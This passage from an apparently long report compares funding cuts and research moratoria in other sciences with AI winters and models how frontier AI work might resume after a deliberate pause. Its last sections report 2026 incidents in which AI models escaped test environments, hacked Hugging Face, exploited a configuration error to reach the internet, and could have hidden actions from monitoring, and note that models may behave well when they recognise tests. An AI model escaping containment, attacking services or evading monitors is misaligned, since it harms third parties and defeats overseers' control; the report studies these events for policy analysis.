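| Playing Go | Early 1980s to 2013 | About one handicap stone a year |
| One production-planning problem | 1988–2003 | About twice as fast each year |
| Mixed integer programming | 1991–2007 | About twice as fast each year |
| Boolean satisfiability | 1994–2011 | Large gains on some problems and none on others |

Only the first two cover the 1970s, and neither is AI research. The figures for magnetic materials are totals for 25 years, so they might not show a slow decade. Factoring records are hard to interpret because people used far more computing for the later ones, about 10,000 times more after 1990.

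Mixed integer programming finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send. Its record separates software gains from hardware gains unusually well, because testers apparently ran successive versions of one commercial solver, CPLEX, on the same hardware and the same 1,852 problems. Those software gains continued through the 1990s, when AI conferences were shrinking. But this was operations research, which had its own customers in industry, and the record has no data from before 1987 to serve as a baseline.

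Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, asks whether any combination of true and false values can make a logical formula true. Researchers in AI and chip design use SAT solvers. Solvers took 1,805 seconds on one problem in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times, which is far more than two years of hardware improvement could explain. Another problem remained unsolved after 3,000 seconds in every test up to 2001. João Marques-Silva, who compiled these times, had chosen the problems to illustrate fast progress. When organisers of the later SAT competitions reused practical and handcrafted problems, solvers took on average only 35% less time after two years.

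Go is the closest of these tasks to AI, and individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most of the programs. In an annual challenge that ran until 2000, programs received extra stones as a handicap and played strong teenagers. The handicap the programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but stayed the same over another three-year period. Progress on a task can therefore stall without any funding cut, and a historian who found three flat years after 1987 could easily attribute them to funding cuts by mistake.

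### Training compute before 2010 and now

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated it for 123 well-known systems. From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months (about 48% growth a year). After 2010, around the time of AlexNet, it doubled about every six months.

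The early trend rests on 19 models in 58 years, or about one every three years, which is too few to show whether growth paused from 1974 to 1980. The trend also seems to conflict with *AI's Sudden Boil*, in which Moravec found that the typical program's computing power hardly changed over the 30 years to 1990. Doubling every 21.3 months would have multiplied training compute by about 120,000 in that time. Both could be right, because milestone models were exceptional and a researcher can train a model for longer on the same machine. But the smooth trend is a poor guide to the computing power an ordinary laboratory could afford.

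Training compute now grows much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth for leading language models at five times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. Most of the increase comes from spending. Training costs rise by 3.5 times a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023:

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2 times a year

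If companies froze their spending on each training run, the computing used per run would grow 1.49 times a year instead of about five times, almost exactly the rate before 2010. Computing would still get cheaper, which is the basis of the hardware overhang argument, but more slowly than in the 1990s. At 49% a year, a fixed budget buys about 120 times as much computing after 12 years. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly after Nordhaus's series ended in 2006, and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s.

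### Work that nobody scored

Performance records cover only tasks that someone thought worth measuring. Grace warns that such tasks may improve faster than others, partly because developers work to raise their scores, as they could in DARPA's speech tests.

The cuts during the downturns fell unevenly, so progress in chess does not show that other AI research continued. If a university had closed its robotics laboratory in 1974 but kept two people working on chess, its chess program could still have gained 40 points a year. Britain lost much of its large-scale robotics after Lighthill's report, but there was no standard annual test of hand-eye robots that would have shown the loss.

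## Studies with a comparison group: funding cuts and moratoria in other sciences

Studies of funding cuts and moratoria in other sciences suggest that research recovers fairly quickly when scientists keep their jobs or find another sponsor, and slowly when they leave. Those cuts and moratoria are better natural experiments than the AI funding cuts. No similar group of researchers escaped the AI cuts, so chess ratings and solver times cannot show what the cuts changed.

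Some biology research was also deliberately halted for safety reasons, in 1974 and again in 2014. Neither halt has a good comparison group, but both are closer to a deliberate pause than any AI winter was.

### Stem-cell research after 2001

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The work was controversial because the cells came from embryos. The Clinton administration invited grant proposals in 2000 but made no awards. In August 2001 President Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. States, companies and private donors could still fund work on new lines.

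In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the effect of this policy by counting the papers that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, separating American authors from foreign ones. For comparison they used 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference was a breakthrough of the same year and similar importance, but the government did not restrict research on it.

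Suppose foreign scientists doubled their follow-on papers on stem cells from 100 to 200 a year, and that American and foreign papers on RNA interference grew at the same rate as each other. American stem-cell papers should then also have doubled, from 100 to 200. If Americans published 82, the estimated loss is 59%, although their output fell by 18%.

The estimated losses for American stem-cell research were:

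- 2001: 51%
- 2002–2003: 59%
- 2004–2007: 29%

By 2007 American output was statistically indistinguishable from foreign output, which gives a recovery time of about six years. But the estimate for a single year is imprecise, so part of the loss may have remained.

American scientists had largely recovered before the government lifted the restrictions in March 2009. Private donations helped. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept this work physically separate from its federally funded research. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities lost about 33% of their expected output on average and recovered almost completely after 2003. Those at other American institutions lost about 46% and recovered only partly.

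Foreign partners also helped. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone fell further. New Jersey was the first state to fund research projects, in December 2005, after the rebound had begun.

The estimated loss depends on the comparison group. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells instead, the American loss was clear only in 2002–2003. They considered this a poor comparison because a laboratory that could not get money for human embryonic cells could easily switch to mouse cells. Easy switching would also help a restart, since a biologist who spent three years on mouse cells would have kept many of the skills needed to return.

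A more basic complication is that Bush's policy provided the first federal grants for this research, about $24 million in 2005, so the study measures the loss against what scientists had expected under Clinton. Its count also includes only papers that cite the early discoveries, so it would miss an American group that found an entirely new way to produce the cells.

### Temporary cuts to one speciality

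In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science by 43%, from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research. Babina, He and colleagues (2023) began *Cutting the Innovation Engine* with this episode and asked what happens to scientists when federal money for their speciality suddenly falls.

The study used payroll records from 2001 to 2017 for every research grant at 22 American universities, covering about 18,000 people. It compared researchers whose narrow field, such as cardiovascular disease, had a temporary fall of at least 40% in federal funding with researchers whose fields never had such a cut. It also adjusted for changes in each university department in each year, so that a general crisis in one biology department, for example, would not distort the result.

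| Outcome | Effect of the cut |
|---|---|
| Researcher's total funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Down by about 80% of the average |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |

Private money replaced some of the lost funding, but it changed the research. The lost publications tended to be basic, widely cited work. The extra patents were less cited and more often belonged to companies. When a private company owned the patent, it had also paid for the research in over 40% of cases. Judged by patents alone, the cuts would have seemed to make scientists more productive.

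The effects came from researchers who had not won a grant recently. Unlike a scientist in the first year of a five-year award, one whose grant was about to end could not wait for the field's budget to recover. The budget did recover, but the individual researchers' funding stayed lower for much longer. So the date when a budget regains its old level can be a misleading measure of recovery, because the new money may go to different people.

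This study suggests two kinds of harm to AI research in the 1980s. The shift towards applied military work probably reduced basic research even while total federal funding was steady. AI researchers who lost grants after 1987 also had fewer private sponsors to turn to than the scientists in this study.

### A grant that arrives a month late

Even a short funding gap can drive people out. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, usually pays for a laboratory through a grant called an R01, which the scientist in charge must renew every few years. Sometimes NIH approves the renewal but the money arrives late. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used tax and census records to follow staff in laboratories where the gap was longer than 30 days and compare them with staff in laboratories without such a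 gap.

In laboratories with only one R01, the interruption increased the share of staff not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of these additional people seem to have left the country permanently.

Most staff therefore stayed in work, and the laboratories got their money. But the increase in people out of work in the United States lasted at least five years, long after the grants had resumed, so restoring a grant did not bring back the people who had left during the gap.

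Tham and colleagues found no such effect in laboratories with several grants, which could presumably pay staff from another grant. Longer gaps were no worse than shorter ones. One likely explanation is that postdoctoral researchers whose contracts are ending have to accept another job within weeks, so most of those who leave do so early. If so, a sponsor that wants to prevent losses has to guarantee salaries before the interruption begins.

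The result would be too high if NIH tended to delay the renewals of weaker laboratories, whose staff were more likely to leave anyway. It also comes from only one type of American grant. A permanent employee of a company would not face the same deadline, even if their project stopped.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwanted scientists from German universities. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many scientists but few buildings, and others the reverse, so Waldinger (2016) could compare the two kinds of loss in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*.

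Losing 10% of scientists reduced a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. Losing 10% of buildings and equipment reduced it by only 0.05 standard deviations. If output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle would fall to about the 42nd percentile after the loss of scientists, and to about the 48th after the loss of buildings and equipment.

The larger difference was in the recovery, as the damage from bombing disappeared in the long run while that from the dismissals remained. Losing leading scientists was especially harmful. One reason may be that a department without its best people finds it harder to attract and train good successors, whereas a government can rebuild a laboratory to the old plan in a few years.

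Many of the dismissed scientists continued their research in Britain or the United States. The estimates therefore measure the loss to German departments, which was larger than the loss to science as a whole. Similarly, when Edinburgh's AI researchers moved to California, Britain lost more than the field did.

According to a London School of Economics summary of the study, research has since become much more dependent on expensive equipment, so the comparison might come out differently today. A robotics group in 1974 could do little without a computer and a mechanical arm, however good its staff were, whereas a mathematician in 1946 could work almost anywhere.

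### The American grant terminations of 2025

The most recent large shock, NIH's 2025 grant terminations, is too new for a study of recovery. NIH terminated 2,291 research grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers demographic groups* (Oliveira and colleagues, 2026). CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* reported that women led a larger share of the training and early-career grants that NIH ended. This research describes who lost money but did not measure the long-term effect on careers.

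*How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* reports that lawsuits led NIH to restore part of the funding, although many awards remained frozen or under review. Congress also rejected most of the president's proposed 2026 cuts to science agencies. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the president's 2027 request again sought deep cuts, including a 55% cut to the National Science Foundation, and the uncertainty made long-term research impossible to plan.

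The best comparison so far concerns economists. *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) studies what happened after news reports in early 2025 that federal agencies were screening grants for a list of words such as "diversity" and "climate crisis". It uses 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists usually publish these drafts soon after writing them, so changes appear in them much sooner than in journal articles.

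The study compared papers from universities that relied heavily on federal research money with papers from less dependent American universities and, separately, with papers from British ones. At the dependent universities, the share of papers using a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to the less dependent ones. The number of papers showed no comparable fall. Total American output declined relative to Britain's, but the estimate was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

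The fall also occurred among papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, and Rohner and colleagues consider self-censorship a better explanation than cancelled grants. About half of the fall was in papers mainly about a sensitive topic, and the rest was in papers that mentioned one while studying something else.

This is the closest measured parallel to relabelling in AI. Counting only the flagged words would mislead in the same way as counting paper titles. But economists need little equipment and few staff, so their steady output is weak evidence about laboratories that lost a grant.

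Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes Eddy, a 60-year-old computational biologist at Harvard whose team has gone. He estimated that losing his funding had set his laboratory back ten years, and said that at his career stage this was "probably not recoverable". He hoped a younger scientist would take over, but Harvard had frozen hiring. His estimate may be too pessimistic, and reporters tend to look for the worst-hit laboratories. But his case fits the evidence from late NIH renewals that money can return to a laboratory after its staff have left.

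### The recombinant-DNA moratorium, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues, including inventors of the technique, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

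The letter was a request with no legal force, yet no violation came to light. The halt was narrow, which probably helped, because a biologist could postpone one experiment and work on another with the same grant and staff. The signatories were also giving up some of their own most promising work, which made it harder for others to dismiss the request as an attack by rivals.

The letter called for the halt to last until researchers had better evaluated the risks or found ways to stop the organisms from spreading, and for an international meeting early the next year to discuss both. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous would still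 have to wait.

The voluntary halt lasted about seven months. Some researchers waited for the detailed NIH guidelines, which came out in June 1976, so their interruption was closer to two years. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT from mid-1976 until early 1977.

Research resumed quickly. Herbert Boyer, one of the letter's signatories, co-founded Genentech in 1976. The next year he and his collaborators got bacteria to make a human hormone, somatostatin, and in 1978 Genentech and its partners used bacteria to make human insulin. Nobody knows how much sooner this would have happened without the moratorium, but a delay of more than a year or two seems unlikely given those dates.

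Some work moved abroad after the moratorium because of the rules that replaced it. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard group took its human insulin experiments to Porton Down, a British government site with the high-security laboratory the group needed. Genentech, which made human insulin first, avoided the strictest requirements by building the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human tissue. So the safety rules affected both where people worked and which method they chose.

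### The pause on pathogen experiments, 2014–2017

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altering bird flu viruses so that the viruses could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared an accident or deliberate misuse. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause to allow time for discussion. The pause lasted about a year because governments needed longer to write their rules.

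The American government imposed a second halt in October 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked scientists who already had grants for such experiments to stop them voluntarily. The halt initially affected about 20 NIH projects. NIH later allowed roughly half of them to continue, partly because some concerned vaccines or the animal tests used to develop treatments.

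The pause was supposed to last until the government had a policy for deciding which of these experiments to fund. An advisory board held meetings, consultants assessed the risks and benefits, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. The health department adopted a review process that December and lifted the pause, 38 months after it began.

Work returned slowly even then, because each proposal for the riskiest experiments needed a separate review. The government's approval of work by Kawaoka and Fouchier became public only in early 2019, and few other projects went through the same process in its first years. Lost skill is unlikely to explain the slow return, since the same two laboratories were ready to continue. The new rules were meant to limit the experiments, so a return to the old level would not have been a sign of success.

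The pause covered only American government money. A laboratory abroad with its own sponsor could continue, and so could a private company in the United States. No equivalent of the stem-cell study shows how much work moved, and the field is so small that one or two laboratories could change the result.

Federal policy kept changing after the pause ended. The government published a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect a year later. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave officials 120 days to replace that policy. A young virologist choosing a career in 2018 had good reason to wonder whether the field would stay open, and such doubt can reduce the number of researchers even while experiments are allowed.

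### Why some fields recovered faster

The table sets these cases beside three from the AI record. Their recovery times are not strictly comparable, because each uses a different measure.

| Case | What researchers lost | What they kept | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells, 2001 | Federal money for new cell lines | Donors, foreign partners, related research | About six years |
| Late NIH renewals | Pay for some staff | The grant itself, once it arrived | Some staff still missing after five years |
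| German dismissals | Scientists | Buildings | Incomplete in the long run |
| German bombing | Buildings and equipment | Scientists | Complete in the long run |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Permission for certain experiments | Staff, grants and other experiments | Major results within about three years |
| Pathogens, 2014 | New federal money for certain experiments | Exempted projects and other research | Slow, because of new rules |
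| DARPA's robot vehicles, 1988 | The main contractor's project | Carnegie Mellon's team | About three years |
| DARPA's speech research, 1976 | A planned second programme | IBM's research and some university staff | Eight years until funding returned |
| British AI, 1973 | Planned expansion and much of its robotics | Small projects in logic and language | About nine and a half years until funders' confidence returned |

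The length of an interruption is, on its own, a poor predictor of lasting damage. A gap of just over a month caused lasting losses among NIH-funded staff, while biologists resumed recombinant-DNA work after seven months with no obvious loss of people. Whether researchers still had a salary and useful work probably mattered more. Length must matter eventually, since people retire and students choose other subjects, but none of these studies covers a complete halt of ten years or more. The British AI record is closer to that case.

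The pattern that AI most clearly shares with the other sciences is the importance of keeping researchers together, as the contrast between Carnegie Mellon's vehicle team and Britain's shortage of researchers under Alvey suggests. The rapid growth of neural network research after 1986 is an exception, because newcomers from other subjects could fill the gap. German departments could not replace their dismissed scientists as easily, perhaps because they needed people with deep experience in a particular subject.

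Alternative sponsors also helped in both records, from Harvard's donors to IBM. But they kept work going during cuts, so their help is little evidence of how to restart a field in which everyone has stopped. Alternative sponsors also weaken a safety halt. The stem-cell restrictions lost much of their effect because scientists at rich universities found money that the rules did not cover.

The AI record contains almost no stated conditions for resuming halted work. The recombinant-DNA letter, by contrast, called for a meeting within months, and the researchers who had stopped helped decide how to resume. The pathogen pause also had a condition, but no deadline, and meeting it took more than three years. In AI, Lighthill's readers at the SRC never said what result would make them fund robotics again, and DARPA's speech programme ended in a dispute over its existing goals. An AI researcher in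 1976 therefore could not know whether to wait one year or ten, so leaving was the sensible choice for anyone without a secure job.

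## Theory: how frontier AI research might resume after a deliberate pause

Writers on AI safety have made three main predictions about the outcome of a deliberate pause in frontier AI research. Capabilities might jump afterward because better hardware accumulated during it, research might resume at about its old speed with some time gained, or the pause might never end. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, but too briefly to show which prediction is right.

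### The hardware overhang argument

A hardware overhang is computing power that accumulates unused during a halt and allows a jump in capability when work resumes. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, made this a central argument against pausing, at a time when GPT-4 was the leading model. Most proposals for a pause covered the training of large models but not the development of new chips, which have many other uses. Nora Belrose expected chips to keep improving as they had between 2006 and 2021, when the performance that a dollar bought doubled every 2.5 years:

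- After ten years: 2^(10/2.5) = 16 times
- After twenty years: 2^(20/2.5) = 256 times

If governments then lifted the pause all at once, every laboratory could start training on the better chips immediately.

Belrose worries mainly that researchers would have too little time to correct mistakes. She says alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, depends on testing a model, noticing bad behaviour, changing the training and testing again. When each model is only a little stronger than the last, researchers can repeat this many times and use well-tested older models to help check new ones. After a large jump, they would get fewer attempts. She thinks almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such jumps.

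Governments could reduce the jump by lifting a pause gradually. For example, they could raise the permitted size of a training run every three months for three years, so companies would use up the accumulated hardware in 12 steps. Belrose replies that the hardware that companies could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubts that governments would keep to a careful schedule. If some countries had never paused, their progress would push the others to lift their restrictions quickly.

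Belrose also predicts a "winter" in alignment research. She argues that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general AI system to study, and most of their theories turned out to be wrong or irrelevant. But nobody had halted AI development then, and during a pause researchers could still study the strongest existing models. Belrose thought GPT-4 was already so well aligned that it could teach them little more. That is harder to believe of the models of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Researchers could learn a lot from models like these without training a stronger one.

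### The search for overhangs in other technologies

If halts usually caused overhangs, the history of other technologies should contain examples. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases in which something outside a technology stopped its progress, an important input kept improving, and progress then sped up until the technology returned to its old trend. He examined several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries on costs and production and the other with 21 case studies of technological progress.

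The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and major progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years before stalling again just short of the pre-war trend.

A lack of money and interest probably caused some of the delay, since even the most expensive record-breaking cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. A company with billions of dollars at stake would not have waited until 1963 to try a jet engine.

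On a graph, the capacity of optical cables looks more like an overhang, because it stopped improving for a time and then rose fast enough to rejoin the earlier trend. The cause was technical, since one new generation of cables needed three changes to work together, whereas most earlier ones had needed only one. Particle accelerators also had slow periods that ended when physicists found better designs. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops work that could have continued.

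Heninger also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry in general became more productive during those years, so alcohol might have become much cheaper to make by the time the ban ended. He found no comparable cost figures from before and after the ban. People drank less after it than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost, although habits could also have changed.

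He suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare:

- Governments seldom remove a ban completely, and often replace it with permanent rules.
- A ban makes investors doubt the technology's future, and their money may not fully return.
- Students choose other careers and experienced staff leave, which takes longer to reverse than a loss of investment.
- Makers of the input lose a customer, so the input may improve more slowly.

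He concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if governments lifted the ban at all.

The absence of examples is useful evidence, but the search had limits. Many of the series had no clear trend, and long halts imposed from outside are uncommon, so there may have been few chances for an overhang to appear. Heninger also describes one of his examples, the 1974 recombinant-DNA moratorium, as a ban on all such experiments, when it covered only certain kinds.

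### Whether AI is different

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog suggests why AI might be an exception. The commenter argues that progress in many technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, so better inputs make little difference while that research is on hold. Progress in AI might instead be limited mainly by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

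The objection is a good one, because the cost of a training run limits even rich companies, but it assumes that chip makers would keep investing as before. Jet engine sales did not depend on racing cars, whereas AI companies are among the chip makers' most important customers. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with calls to slow AI development in 2026, noting that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company. If a pause did reduce those orders, fewer new chips would accumulate.

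During a pause, companies might still buy chips to run existing models for customers. They could switch some of these chips to training when the pause ended. A pause that stopped only training would therefore leave a larger overhang than one that also reduced the use of AI products.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* treats a recent hardware shortage as strong evidence against a sudden jump past nearly every obstacle to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The shortage does suggest that companies were already using most of the chips they could get, but it is weaker evidence about the end of a long pause, when supply might have caught up. The post also discusses how long companies would take to use up an overhang. If they needed two years to build data centres and learn to run larger training jobs, researchers would have much more time to react than if they needed two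 months.

### A two-year pause in numbers

The size of the jump depends mostly on what happens to chip supplies during the pause. Suppose that without a pause, training compute would have kept growing fivefold each year, Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models. After two years, it would have reached 25 times its starting level.

With a pause, the level on resumption could vary widely. If nobody added or replaced chips, companies would restart at 1 time the old level. If they spent the same amount on a training run as before but bought better chips, they would gain 2^(2/2.5), or 1.74 times, at Belrose's rate. Epoch AI's more recent rate of 49% a year gives 1.49², or 2.22 times. If companies kept building data centres and their total stock of computing power grew 2.5 times a year, they could restart at 6.25 times. (The 2.5 is an assumption, chosen to represent growth at half the unpaused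 rate.)

The last column below shows how many years the paused path would lag behind the unpaused one if fivefold annual growth then resumed. This delay is log(25 / level on resumption) / log 5.

| Computing power during the pause | Level on resumption | Share of unpaused level | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks frozen | 1 | 4% | 24 months |
| Fixed budget, chips improve at Belrose's rate | 1.74 | 7% | 20 months |
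| Fixed budget, chips improve at Epoch AI's rate | 2.22 | 9% | 18 months |
| Chip stocks grow 2.5 times a year | 6.25 | 25% | 10 months |

In every case, the paused path stays below the unpaused one, so the world gains some time. But when stocks grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, the first new training run could be 6.25 times as large as the last one before the pause, which is more than the fivefold increase of a normal year. Without a pause, a company would probably have released several AI models during that growth, and researchers could have studied each of them. The model supports this part of Belrose's argument, even though the pause has gained ten months overall.

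A complete return to the old trend would be much harder. A year after the pause ended, training compute on the unpaused path would have reached 125 times its starting level. To catch up in that year, companies that restarted at 6.25 times the starting level would need to increase their training compute 20-fold, and those that restarted at 2.22 times would need a 56-fold increase. They would have to obtain the chips, electricity and data centres very quickly.

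Companies could make a larger first jump by using more of their chips for a single run. If a company normally used 10% of its computing power for its largest run and raised this to 40% after the pause, the jump would grow from 6.25 times to 25 times, the same as the unpaused level. It could do this only once or twice before it ran out of spare chips, and it would have fewer left for customers.

Better training methods could also build up. Suppose researchers find ways to get twice as much from the same computing power each year, and continue this work in small experiments during the pause:

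- A normal year's progress: 5 × 2 = 10 times
- The first run after the pause: 6.25 × 2² = 25 times
- The unpaused level after two years: 25 × 2² = 100 times

The first run would now represent 2.5 times a normal year's progress, compared with 1.25 times when only hardware improved. A pause that allowed all small-scale research could therefore cause a larger jump than one that halted research more broadly. The broader halt would be harder to enforce and would probably stop some useful safety work.

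These figures measure the resources that go into a model, and its abilities do not rise in proportion to those resources. Belrose notes that returns to training compute diminish quite sharply. The calculation doesn't show whether a run with 6.25 times as much computing power would produce only a modestly better model or one that can do an important task for the first time.

### Why a pause might become permanent

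In the same 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett was more worried that a pause would not end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed date for lifting them. This could happen if governments passed an indefinite ban, kept extending a temporary one, or set safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them.

Germany's nuclear power policy is an example of a temporary halt that lasted. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government announced a three-month moratorium, which became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. Barnett also pointed to the 1958 moratorium on nuclear weapons tests, which preceded the 1963 treaty banning tests above ground. That case is less clear, because the first halt collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

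The condition for ending a pause could make an extension likely. Suppose a law allowed training to resume once a company had proved its next model safe. A model might behave well during tests because it recognised that it was being tested, and researchers have no reliable way to rule this out. An honest regulator might then refuse permission every year, even if legislators had expected a delay of six months.

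Politics could have the same effect. Heninger argues in AI Impacts that the coalition that won a temporary ban would still exist when the ban was about to expire, while the banned industry would have lost money and influence. AI companies might keep more influence than most banned industries, since they could still sell existing models under a ban on training new ones.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* uses American nuclear regulation to show that rules can prevent good outcomes along with bad ones. It says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, founded in 1975, prevented any new plant from being built until 2023. That is exaggerated, since utilities completed many reactors in the late 1970s and 1980s. But they ordered very few new ones, which shows that an industry can decline for decades without a formal ban. The piece also describes a pause that would last only until a new AI regulator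 was ready to work. That condition is easier to meet than proof of safety, though a government could still delay the regulator.

The overhang argument makes a permanent pause more likely. If officials believe that ending a pause will cause a dangerous jump in AI capabilities, and that the jump grows every year, then each year they have more reason to extend the pause. Heninger's findings would have the opposite effect, since officials who expected research to restart slowly would have less reason to fear ending the pause.

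Cheaper computing would also make a long pause harder to enforce. At Belrose's rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $250 million in five years and about $63 million in ten, even without better methods. Many more companies and governments could then afford to break the rules in secret. A ban could remain law indefinitely but become less and less effective, and the people who ignored it would probably be among the least careful.

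### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack in July. The company said in August that it had stopped some uses of its most advanced models in its research clusters, including runs in which the models could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards successful behaviour. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks, and expand its monitoring.

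By the time OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, it had resumed smaller-scale training, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said it first wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs, but did not say in that statement how much evidence would be enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company described its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models grow more capable, not simply a reaction to the attack. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said it was urgent to prepare for similar development outside the company.

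The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and some of these let them reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool many websites use, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring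 models and shutting them down. The pause therefore produced safety work on existing models, which Belrose had expected to be of little value.

OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough. Earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

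### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a large collection of data. The delay was not a response to an incident, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

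Anthropic is using the time to improve security and alignment. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees are to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei, who supports slowing down, expects it to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all. That would be a mild version of the catch-up that Belrose predicted.

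The transfers also affect how easily Anthropic could resume. An engineer who spends two months protecting a training cluster is still paid, works with the company's systems and can return for the next training run. After two years, some of these engineers might prefer their new work, and others might have joined a competitor that had not paused.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October. The writer still believes Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, so its customers saw no pause.

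| Company | What it paused | Length | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Safer research environments and more monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer; still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI required more evidence from smaller runs |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Security tests, repairs and better shutdown systems |
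| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Still in force in early December; Anthropic will extend it if security is not good enough by January |

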